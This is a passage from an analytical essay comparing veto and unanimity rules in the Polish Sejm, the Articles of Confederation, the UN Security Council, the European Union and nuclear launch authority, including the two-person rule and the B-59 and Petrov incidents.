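The reformer Stanisław Konarski saw the last of these periods and called for an end to the veto in 1761. Zintegrowana Platforma Edukacyjna, a Polish teaching site, quotes his warning that anarchy was gradually taking over everything and would end in the loss of liberty.

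### The price of one veto

Magnates (wealthy landowners) and foreign governments bribed deputies to break up sessions. *Między wolnością a kryzysem*, a study of the Sejm from 1697 to 1763, lists Russia, Prussia, the Holy Roman Empire, France and to some extent Sweden among the states that interfered. Russia and Prussia used vetoes to stop reforms that would have strengthened Poland-Lithuania.

A foreign government that wanted to break up the Sejm needed only one of about 200 deputies and, unlike a developer who needs one particular plot, could choose which one. It therefore had little reason to pay any of them much.

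Suppose each of 200 deputies independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sell his veto. The chance that at least one will sell is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The chance that any given deputy would sell his veto would have to fall to about 0.35% for a session to have even a 50% chance of containing no seller.

### The defence of the veto

At the Sejm of 1616, a deputy argued that only the right of protest allowed the nobles to protect their freedom from harmful laws. Czapliński thinks this argument has some merit. Polish kings could distribute estates, honorary offices and money, and many deputies had no firm opinions. A king could therefore have bought a majority, much as Robert Walpole did in the British Parliament. Under unanimity, he had to worry about every deputy he had not won over.

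The veto thus made it expensive to bribe the legislature into passing a law and cheap to bribe it into blocking one. This was sensible while the main danger was a king who wanted to pass bad laws, but became harmful once the main danger was a neighbouring state that wanted no laws to pass.

Some historians also credit the search for unanimity with making deputies listen to one another. Choińska-Mika describes a parliamentary culture in which members weighed votes instead of counting them and tried to persuade opponents rather than drown them out. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč argues that the veto helped sustain limited government and religious tolerance while much of Europe suffered religious conflict and despotism.

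The productive sessions before 1652 give this view some support, but they worked partly because members did not apply the rule strictly. The veto also protected only those who held it. In 1634 the nobles wanted to put a special tax on townspeople, but King Władysław IV refused and obtained a much lighter general tax instead.

### Sessions without the veto

Polish nobles could also form a confederation, a league that decided by majority vote. In the eighteenth century, the members of a Sejm sometimes formed one and met as a confederated Sejm. They could then pass by majority a law that any one deputy could have blocked in an ordinary session.

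Reforms between 1764 and 1766 introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters. Conservatives resisted with foreign support, and in 1768 the Cardinal Laws reaffirmed the veto. A confederated Sejm abolished it in the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which made majority rule permanent.

The new constitution did not last. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia, ratified the second of three partitions of the country by its neighbours. The third ended the state two years later. Majority voting had made the reform possible, but it also made it easier to extract consent to the partition. A liberum veto at Grodno almost certainly would not have stopped the armies, but it could have denied the partition parliamentary approval.

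### One state in thirteen

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect on 1 March 1781. Major decisions in Congress, including those on war, treaties and borrowing, needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, so five states could block them. An amendment needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures, so one state could block it. Congress had no power to tax and had to ask the states for money. Nine states could therefore approve a loan, but giving Congress a tax to repay it required an amendment, which all thirteen had to approve.

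Congress had asked the states in February 1781 for the power to collect a 5% duty on most imports to pay the war debt. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), the request did not originally need every state's approval. If fighting prevented a legislature from meeting, the duty could begin once the other states had agreed. Less than a month later the Articles came into force, which turned the request into an amendment.

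By the autumn of 1782, twelve states had ratified. Rhode Island refused in November. According to the Center's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023), some people there feared that the duty would make Congress independent of the states, and others did not want the government to pay full value for debt that speculators had bought cheaply. In December Virginia withdrew its approval, and the proposal failed.

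Congress tried again in April 1783. This time the duty would last only 25 years, and the states would appoint the collectors. The text of the proposal, in the Center's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), also guarded against a change of mind like Virginia's. Any state could veto the duty by refusing to agree to it, but once every state had agreed, no state could withdraw on its own.

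In a February 1786 report, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1*, a congressional committee found that seven states had granted the duty in a usable form. Pennsylvania and Delaware had made their grants conditional on action by all the others, as in an assurance contract. Rhode Island, New York, Maryland and Georgia had not granted it. Rhode Island agreed the following month, but New York did not.

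New York had ratified the 1781 duty within weeks, while British troops occupied its main port and the state could not collect revenue there. It repealed that approval in 1783 and introduced its own import duty after the troops left. The Center's *Introduction to Ratification in New York* (2023) puts the income from the state duty at between $100,000 and $225,000 a year, from a third to more than half of the state's revenue. Much of this came from people in other states, because half the foreign goods consumed in Connecticut and New Jersey arrived through New York. The duty cost Connecticut about £50,000 a year and New Jersey about £30,000.

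The New York Senate rejected the federal duty by 11 to 7 in 1785. The next year the legislature offered to accept it if New York could collect the money itself and pay Congress in the state's own paper currency. Congress refused. Melancton Smith, a New York delegate, objected that Congress had accepted grants from other states that also departed from its plan. But Congress could not use New York's paper money to pay lenders in the Netherlands. In February 1787 the state Assembly voted 38 to 19 for a version that Congress still could not accept, which ended the proposal.

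When unanimous agreement takes years to reach, early supporters have time to withdraw. Between 1781 and 1786, each of the thirteen states approved a federal import duty at some point, but never all at the same time. New York was willing when Rhode Island refused, but had changed its mind by the time Rhode Island agreed.

Meanwhile the debt was becoming harder to pay. The committee reported that Congress had received about $2.46 million from the states in just over four years. Over the last fourteen months, receipts had averaged about $371,000 a year, too little even to run the federal government in peacetime. Congress needed $577,000 for interest on its foreign debts by June 1787, and another $1.25 million would fall due on French and Dutch loans that year. Johnson notes in *Impost Begat Convention* that no state paid anything in response to Congress's 1786 request for funds. He argues that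 the Dutch loans mattered most, because the country expected to need Dutch credit in its next war.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

Six days after New York's final vote, Congress called a convention to revise the Articles. Rhode Island refused to send delegates. Under the existing rule, it could have defeated any amendment the convention proposed, but the convention wrote a new constitution instead. Under Article VII, the Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so.

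Besides lowering the threshold, Article VII changed the consequences of refusing. A state that rejected an amendment to the Articles kept the existing union on the existing terms, but a state that rejected the Constitution could be left outside the union the others had formed.

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed within five weeks. More than 70% of the delegates to New York's ratifying convention had won election as opponents of the Constitution. But by the time they voted, enough states had ratified for it to take effect without New York. Johnson points out that New York City could plausibly have broken away to join the new union. Albany would then have been in a small landlocked country that paid the city's import duties.

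Rhode Island held out longest. Its voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238 in a referendum that many supporters boycotted. Congress threatened economic sanctions if the state had not called a ratifying convention by 15 January 1790. Two days after the deadline, the legislature called one after the governor broke a tie, and Rhode Island ratified in May. Nine states could not legally bind the other four, but they could make it very expensive to stay out.

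Alexander Hamilton summed up the sequence as "Impost begat Convention", an impost being an import duty. Johnson argues that the confederation would probably have survived with minor changes if Congress had obtained its duty, though he acknowledges this is speculation. If he is right, Rhode Island and New York helped create a much stronger national government than the one they had refused to fund. A member with a veto can lose more by using it than by giving way if the others can start again without that member.

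### How the two vetoes compare

Buying a veto was much easier in the Sejm than under the Articles. One of about 200 deputies was enough, whereas buying a state's veto would normally have meant winning over a majority in one house of its legislature. If each deputy and each state independently had a 1% chance of selling its veto, at least one of the 200 deputies would sell 87% of the time, compared with 12% for the thirteen states. But New York didn't need a bribe to refuse, because the revenue from its port gave it a reason that it would still have had after the next election.

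The bad measures that the two rules stopped are harder to identify. Opponents of the federal duty, such as the New York politician Abraham Yates, predicted large numbers of customs officers, special courts and the end of state sovereignty. The Constitution gave Congress the power to tax anyway, so the vetoes only delayed what these opponents feared. In Poland-Lithuania the veto may have discouraged kings from proposing oppressive laws. Proposals that nobody made leave few records, so counting broken sessions shows the harm the veto did but not this possible benefit.

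The two ways around unanimity treated dissenters differently. A confederated Sejm could outvote objecting deputies, and its decisions applied to the whole country. The American states that ratified the Constitution went ahead without the others, which could join later. They could do this because a union of nine or ten states could still collect duties and repay loans. Deputies could not have left a dissenting province out of a reformed Poland-Lithuania so easily, especially with Russia and Prussia ready to intervene.

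### Other causes of decline

The liberum veto explains only some of the Sejm's failures. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these to the veto, which leaves 21 with other causes. The monarchy and the Senate also lost influence during the seventeenth century, magnates grew more powerful, and deputies felt more tightly bound by local instructions.

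These changes help explain why the ideal of unanimity did limited damage before 1652 and much more afterwards. They also make the veto's effect hard to isolate. The government was too weak to protect the Sejm from foreign bribes, and the Sejm could not strengthen the government without passing laws. Even a Sejm that worked well might not have saved the country from Russia and Prussia.

The effect of the voting rule is clearer for the American import duty. Twelve states had approved the 1781 proposal, so any threshold below thirteen would have let it pass. The financial crisis also had other causes. The end of the war had weakened the case for a strong Congress, and a depression made taxes harder to collect. The states also failed to pay the sums that Congress could already request without an amendment.

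Both unions are well known partly because their unanimity rules caused so much trouble. Groups that decide unanimously without a crisis attract less attention, so these two cases do not show how often such a rule fails. In both, the result of failing to agree was also getting worse, as debts fell due in America and stronger neighbours increasingly threatened Poland-Lithuania. A union with little debt and peaceful neighbours could have survived many more vetoes.

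## Vetoes in the Security Council and the European Union

In the League of Nations, which preceded the United Nations, any member of the governing council could block a decision, much as any deputy could in the Sejm. The governments that founded the UN in 1945 kept the veto but gave it to only five states. Article 27 of the UN Charter limits this veto to matters of substance. Any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can pass a procedural decision.

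In 1971, the International Court of Justice accepted that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* describes an extreme case from 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, although only one permanent member voted for it.

### The bargain of 1945

According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and the founders of the United Nations hoped that a veto would keep the major powers committed to the new organization. The major powers also wanted to be able to block enforcement measures that might involve their own troops. Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of nations. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them that if they defeated the veto, they would have to report at home that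 they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

Defenders of the veto still argue that it keeps the strongest states inside the institution. Germany, Japan and Italy left the League in the 1930s, while no permanent member has left the UN. This is weak evidence, since nearly every state without a veto, including India and Brazil, has also stayed. The argument is more convincing for 1945. The United States Senate had kept the country out of the League and might well have rejected a Charter that let other states decide when Americans would fight.

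Defenders also argue that the veto stops the Council from authorising a war against one of its strongest members. The Korean War shows what can happen when a permanent member is absent. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion, and by the end of the year troops under the UN flag were fighting the army of the People's Republic of China. A Soviet veto might not have prevented this, because President Truman had ordered air and naval support for South Korea before the Council made this recommendation.

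### The record since 1946

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the vetoes Russia and China cast on 17 September and the one Russia cast on 30 October. It omits two vetoes cast in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General.

| State | 1946–1989 | 1990 to early November 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 |
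| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 |

States use the veto most when they expect to lose the vote. In the UN's first twenty years most members leaned towards the West, so the Soviet Union vetoed often, and 51 of its vetoes blocked applications for membership. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, after decolonisation had changed the majority. Since then it has used the veto more than any other state, most often to protect Israel.

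Vetoes have recently become more frequent again. The five members cast 36 in the 25 years to 2014, or about 1.4 a year, and 47 in the following ten years. France and Britain last cast a veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama.

### Shielding allies

The main criticism of the veto is that its holders use it to protect themselves and their allies. In September 2025 the ten elected members of the Security Council proposed a resolution demanding an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Fourteen of the fifteen members voted for it, and the United States vetoed it. TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'* counts this as the sixth American veto of its kind since October 2023.

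The case for the resolution was strong, because civilians were dying in large numbers and states with very different interests, including Britain, China and Pakistan, agreed on the text. The United States objected that it did not condemn Hamas or recognize Israel's right to defend itself. The resolution might not have stopped the fighting, since neither side was certain to obey it. A ceasefire that the United States helped to negotiate took effect about three weeks later. This suggests that American pressure mattered more than the Council's vote, but also that the United States could have applied that pressure sooner.

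A veto can also hide information. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China blocked the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (The National, 2026) reports that Britain's ambassador accused Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. If she is right, Russia stopped an investigation into its own conduct. Russia and China reply that the sanctions ended in October 2025, so the panel had no legal basis. On the British view, the sanctions remain in force and the veto ended only the monitoring.

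Article 27 of the Charter partly addresses conflicts of interest by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. Security Council Report notes eight cases in which members complied between 1946 and 1951, but hardly any since 1960. Russia vetoed resolutions about its own invasion of Ukraine. Even if members followed the rule again, a permanent member could still veto sanctions or the use of force against itself, because the duty to abstain does not cover coercive measures. It also does not cover votes about an ally's dispute.

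### Preventing a wider war

Vetoes on Syria plausibly helped to keep great powers from fighting each other. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria, ten of them jointly with China. Both countries had abstained in March 2011 when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. A NATO air campaign followed, and the Libyan government fell. When Russia and China vetoed the first draft on Syria that October, Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a warning.

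A similar campaign in Syria would have targeted a government that Russia was arming. After September 2015, it would also have pitted Western aircraft against forces that Russian aircraft were supporting. A large coalition was harder to assemble without the Council's authority.

The early Syrian drafts did not authorise force, however, and Western governments had their own reasons for staying out. The British Parliament voted against air strikes in 2013. A veto also could not physically prevent an attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in 2018 without the Council's approval, but took care to avoid Russian forces. The vetoes probably reduced the risk of a wider war somewhat. They also blocked milder measures in a conflict that had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015.

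Iran's ambassador made a similar argument in April 2026, when Russia and China vetoed a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. According to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), he said the draft would have given political and legal cover for further unlawful acts against his country. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but legal authority is one of the few things a Council vote can reliably grant or withhold.

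### Vetoes that leave no record

The number of vetoes cast is a poor measure of how much the veto blocks. Sponsors usually circulate an official draft only if they expect it to pass, so a private veto threat can end a proposal before there is a draft on record. Security Council Report calls this a "pocket veto" and says such threats prevented meaningful action in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. In 1999 NATO intervened in Kosovo without asking the Council for authorization because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to refuse.

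Official data can make the gap worse. The UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024) publishes a dataset of Council votes that covers only adopted resolutions, so a researcher who relied on it alone would find no successful vetoes.

Some vetoes did less harm than the record suggests, because the sponsors knew their draft would fail and forced a vote to embarrass the state that blocked it. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that many vetoes result from tactical struggles of this kind. Russia was defending its own record, but every member has this incentive.

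A permanent member's vote against a failed draft is not always a veto. On 30 October 2026 Russia proposed a one-year extension of the UN mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against, and eleven abstained. The American vote was not a veto, because the draft fell short of the required nine votes anyway (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

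Earlier that day Russia had vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty. In Lederer's account, this draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one. The American ambassador later described it as a one-year extension, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). On either account, both drafts would have kept some UN presence for at least six months. Neither was adopted, so the 35-year-old mission lost its mandate the next day. Blocking the drafts could not preserve the status quo, because the mission would close by default. The European Union's ambassador complained of a hasty withdrawal with no proper transition.

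### Ways round the Council

In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Security Council, the General Assembly adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including force. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, because referral is procedural and can't be vetoed. The Assembly can also convene itself by majority vote, but its recommendations need two thirds of the members present and voting.

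The procedure worked best in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt. The Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which could deploy because Egypt consented and the United States pressed its allies to withdraw. In 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. Neither step stopped the war. The Assembly can recommend action, but it cannot impose binding sanctions. It has recommended support for military action under this procedure only once, in Korea in 1951.

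A more recent reform, resolution 76/262 of April 2022, makes vetoes politically harder to use. The General Assembly must meet within ten working days of each veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* reports that the Assembly had held fifteen such meetings before the debate on Western Sahara in November 2026.

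States that cast vetoes now explain them to the whole membership, although the resolution does not oblige them to speak. Security Council Report concludes that this has made the Council more accountable but has not curtailed the veto. Vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. In Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the General Assembly's president concedes that a debate cannot replace effective action by the Council.

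France and Mexico have proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but France was the only permanent member among them. A similar code of conduct had 130 supporters, of which only France and Britain were permanent members. Both countries had already stopped using the veto.

Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Россия поставила жесткое условие по ООН*, Kirill Logvinov, a senior official in Russia's foreign ministry, rules out even limiting the veto's use. He calls it a burden of special responsibility that helps states find lasting compromises. By Coleman's measure, the Council has very little power to act, and any of the five can block an amendment that would increase it.

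### Unanimity in the European Union

The European Union uses both majority voting and unanimity. For most laws on trade, farming and the single market, ministers need a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the member states (currently fifteen of 27) with at least 65% of the population. No state can block such a law alone, but thirteen can, as can a smaller group of at least four with more than 35% of the population.

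The EU still requires unanimity for foreign policy, sanctions, defence, most taxation, the long-term budget, new members and treaty changes. Pettini's *Ungarns Blockade* attributes the foreign policy rule to the EU's origins as an economic community. Its members took up foreign policy later and considered it too sensitive to decide by majority.

The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia last six months, and all 27 governments have to agree to each renewal, so each government has regular opportunities to use its veto. The sanctions lapse unless they are renewed, like the mission in Western Sahara. A government can therefore threaten to end an existing policy as well as refuse a new one.

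Hungary has often won concessions in return for its consent. In June 2022 the other states exempted pipeline oil from their ban on Russian crude and dropped the head of the Russian Orthodox Church from the sanctions list. In December 2022 Hungary stopped blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine as part of a wider bargain in which the other states withheld €6.3 billion in EU funds from Hungary instead of €7.5 billion.

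A year later, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could open membership talks with Ukraine. The day before, the European Commission had released about €10 billion to Hungary, saying the country had met its conditions on judicial independence. Critics saw the money as payment for consent. Euronews' *Passerelles, 7. cikk, kávészünetek* (2026) lists such "coffee breaks" in its title as one way the EU works around a veto.

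Landlocked Hungary depended on pipeline oil more than most members did, so some of these concessions reflect a real difference in costs, but others look more like payments to a holdout.

### Four ways round one member

The EU treaties allow a state to abstain from a foreign policy decision and decline to carry it out, while accepting that the decision commits the Union. Officials call this constructive abstention. Such abstentions block a decision only if the abstaining states make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained in this way in February 2022, when the EU began to pay for weapons for Ukraine. The option works well for a government that objects to taking part, but it does not prevent a government from using its veto to stop everyone else or to demand concessions for letting them proceed.

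The treaties also contain *passerelles*, or bridging clauses, that let governments move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without amending them. Leaders could use one for most of foreign policy, though not for military decisions. But every government has to agree to the switch, including those most likely to be outvoted afterwards, and under the general clause any national parliament can stop it.

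Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the other members can suspend a state's voting rights if they first agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently violated the Union's values. A procedure against Hungary has been open since 2018, but the other members have not reached that agreement, and Pettini notes that Hungary could rely first on Poland and later on Slovakia. Two states that expect the same treatment can protect each other indefinitely. The other members also cannot expel a state.

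The EU can sometimes avoid a unanimous vote by choosing a different legal basis. Until December 2025, the freeze on about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets depended on unanimous renewal every six months. Ministers then used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, to prohibit any return of the money. They set no date for renewing the ban. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the decision.

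This changed the default as well as the threshold. One government could previously release the assets by refusing to renew the freeze, but now releasing them would take a new decision that most governments supported. Orbán argued that the majority had unlawfully set aside the unanimity rule. The EU's supporters replied that returning so much money to Russia would threaten Europe's economy, so the article applied. If the article can be read that broadly, other states have reason to wonder whether a majority could bypass their vetoes in the next emergency.

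### What happened to the Ukraine loan

Majority voting did not solve the related problem of lending the frozen assets to Ukraine. Most of the money was held at Euroclear, a financial depository in Belgium. The Belgian government feared that Russia would sue, and the other states would not give it the guarantees it wanted. They might have outvoted Belgium, but they were reluctant to make it carry that risk. The obstacle came from the task itself, because most of the money was in one country.

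In December the leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets, at no cost to Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. But using the EU budget as security required changing the budget rules, which still needed every state's consent. In February 2026 Hungary held up both the loan and a twentieth package of sanctions. The Bulgarian report *Да се спрат правата на Унгария като член на ЕС* points out that all 27 states had approved the loan before Christmas, and that Ukraine was expected to run out of money in early April.

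Hungary said it would continue to block both measures until it again received Russian oil through a pipeline that crosses Ukraine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EU fails to pass new sanctions targeting Russia due to Hungary's objection* (2026), deliveries had stopped in January after what Ukrainian officials described as a Russian drone attack. Without providing evidence, Orbán accused Ukraine of withholding the oil. Slovakia also refused to approve the sanctions, so they would have lacked unanimous support even if Hungary had dropped its veto.

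Hungary continued to use its veto on Ukraine's EU membership after the April 2026 election, in which Péter Magyar replaced Orbán, whom many in Brussels had blamed for the deadlock. The Russian state outlet RT reported in *Hungary blocks EU's Ukraine fast track plan as bloc splits on Russia* that Magyar claimed in June to have made other leaders remove a clause on faster accession from a joint declaration. In September, Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reported a further veto. Admitting a member is also harder to reverse than a loan or a sanctions package, which gives any government more reason to insist on its consent.

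### Proceeding without the blocker

In both institutions, much of the harm from inaction falls on people who have no vote. Gazans and Syrians have no seat of their own on the Security Council, and Ukraine is outside the EU. But when one EU government blocks aid to Ukraine, the others also lose, because they consider Russia a threat to themselves. They therefore have a stronger motive to get round a veto than Security Council members far from a conflict often have.

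EU members have better means of dealing with a veto than Security Council members do. They can lend or give their own money, and Hungary cannot stop Germany from sending weapons to Ukraine. Since 2025 they have issued statements on Ukraine in the name of 26 states. They can also make obstruction expensive for Hungary by withholding its EU funds, while nobody has similar leverage over the United States, Russia or China. Working without Hungary still has drawbacks, since national loans lack the security of the common budget and a statement by 26 governments cannot impose EU sanctions.

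States acting without the Security Council can impose their own sanctions, send aid or defend a country that has been attacked, but they cannot make their sanctions binding on the whole world or obtain the Council's authority to use force. After Russia ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea in 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish what it finds, but Russia has no duty to answer its questions and can dismiss its reports as the work of hostile governments.

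## One key or two for nuclear weapons

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a state with nuclear weapons must decide in advance who may start their use and who may stop it. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described the difficulty to a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, calling it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable on a proper order, because an enemy who hoped to disable them would have a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization.

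"Always" and "never" correspond roughly to liveness and safety in computing. Initiative rights serve "always", and vetoes serve "never". Feaver warns that measures for one goal can compromise the other. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation but also gave more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

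### Alone at the top, in pairs below

The president of the United States alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. The defense secretary's only role is to give advice if asked. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* notes that many people wrongly believe the secretary has to confirm the order.

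The U.S. president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons rests largely on policy tradition. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. It began partly as a restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that sole authority, like other early reforms, was meant to keep rogue commanders from launching on their own. It therefore reduces the unilateralist's curse by letting only one person start a nuclear war, but it does not check that person's judgment.

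Nobody below the president may act alone. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical components, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launch crews follow the same principle, so each officer can stop the other by refusing to take part.

Coded locks, known as permissive action links, keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Whoever controls the code can veto the weapon's use, even if a crew has physical possession of it. Feaver points out that locks are only as good as the rules about who holds the codes and the people who follow those rules. Subordinates may find ways around controls that threaten to stop them from doing their jobs, and not tell their superiors.

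The two-person rule and the locks stop a launch the president did not order, but they do much less to stop an unwise launch the president did order. Officers check that an order is genuine, and they have a duty to refuse it if it is illegal. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to discussion and a revised order than to a refusal.

Public information about other countries suggests a similar pattern. In Britain only the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and launching them from a submarine takes several members of the crew. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In France the president gives the order, and the chief of the defence staff is responsible for ensuring that it is carried out.

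Russia's published doctrine also leaves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have communications briefcases like the president's, but outsiders don't know whether one of them has to agree. Russia's Perimeter system reportedly allows retaliation if an attack kills the leadership.

### What a second key changes

Suppose that each person with a key would wrongly launch one time in 100 when a launch is unjustified, and would wrongly fail to act on 5% of valid orders. If people err independently, the results are:

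| Who must agree | A wrongful launch happens | A valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two people | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.73% |

A second key makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely, a reduction of 0.99 percentage points, but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails, an increase of 4.75 points. It is therefore an improvement if β, the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones, is above 4.75/0.99, or about 4.8.

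Requiring any two of three people is better in both respects than relying on one person. However, someone has to reach at least two of the three in time. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Identifying the attack and sending the order take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

The figure of one in 10,000 for two people also holds only if the second person judges independently of the first, and obedience makes that unlikely. If the second person goes along with nine out of ten wrongful launches by the first, the risk is 0.9%, compared with 1% for one key. If the second person still fails to act on 5% of valid orders, the second key is worth having only if β is above 47.5.

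Military training encourages this kind of deference for good reason, since a deterrent would not be credible if crews debated every order. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Officers who would ask such questions are therefore less likely to hold a key.

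A second source of evidence can protect against a false alarm better than a second person can, because people who think for themselves can still make the same mistake if they see the same false data. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the American warning system, and screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Another official looking at the same screens would have helped little. Officers discovered the error when they checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles.

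AI developers use two-person authorization to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization for access to the weights among its security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring approval from several parties for access to storage that contains them. These controls make it harder for one dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen account, to take the weights. They work less well if two employees collude or approvers accept requests out of habit. They also don't address a company's decision to train or release a dangerous model, because everyone with access may be following that decision properly.

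### Submarine B-59

The best-known case of one officer preventing a nuclear launch took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers had found the Soviet submarine B-59 and were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew were suffering in extreme heat, had lost contact with Moscow, and could easily have mistaken the charges for an attack.

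In the popular account, three officers had to agree before the submarine B-59 could fire its nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, wanted to fire. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. If this is right, one correct actor with a veto was enough to stop a potentially disastrous act. It was also partly luck, since Arkhipov happened to be aboard and the usual arrangement reportedly required only the captain and the political officer to agree.

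The evidence for a two-to-one vote is weak. The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, who described it decades later. He recalled Savitsky shouting that war might already have started and ordering the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But in his account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Other veterans of the mission have questioned whether Savitsky ever gave the order to prepare the torpedo.

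In his 1997 account, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns, and he said the captain could have taken this for an attack and dived. Historians disagree about whether the officers could use the torpedo without permission from Moscow. Svetlana Savranskaya, who studied the Soviet evidence, concluded in 2005 that the submariners were unlikely to fire a nuclear torpedo deliberately, but that conditions on board could have led to an accident.

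Arkhipov may well have helped prevent a disaster, but he may have done it by calming his captain rather than by using a formal veto. A colleague without a veto could have done the same if the captain was willing to listen.

### Petrov's warning

Stanislav Petrov had no veto over a launch either. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

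Petrov judged whether a warning was true, but people above him had the power to respond. His influence resembled that of a chair who controls the agenda, because the leaders were less likely to consider retaliation if nobody told them of an attack. They might have held back even if he had reported one, especially as the radar showed nothing. His judgment probably reduced the risk of war, but we can't know that it prevented one. If the attack had been real, calling it a false alarm would have used up some of the few minutes the leaders had to respond.

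### Requiring a second official

The political scientist Richard Betts and the legal scholar Matthew Waxman propose in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017) that an order to use nuclear weapons first should require certification by two officials. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be needed if the country was already under nuclear attack.

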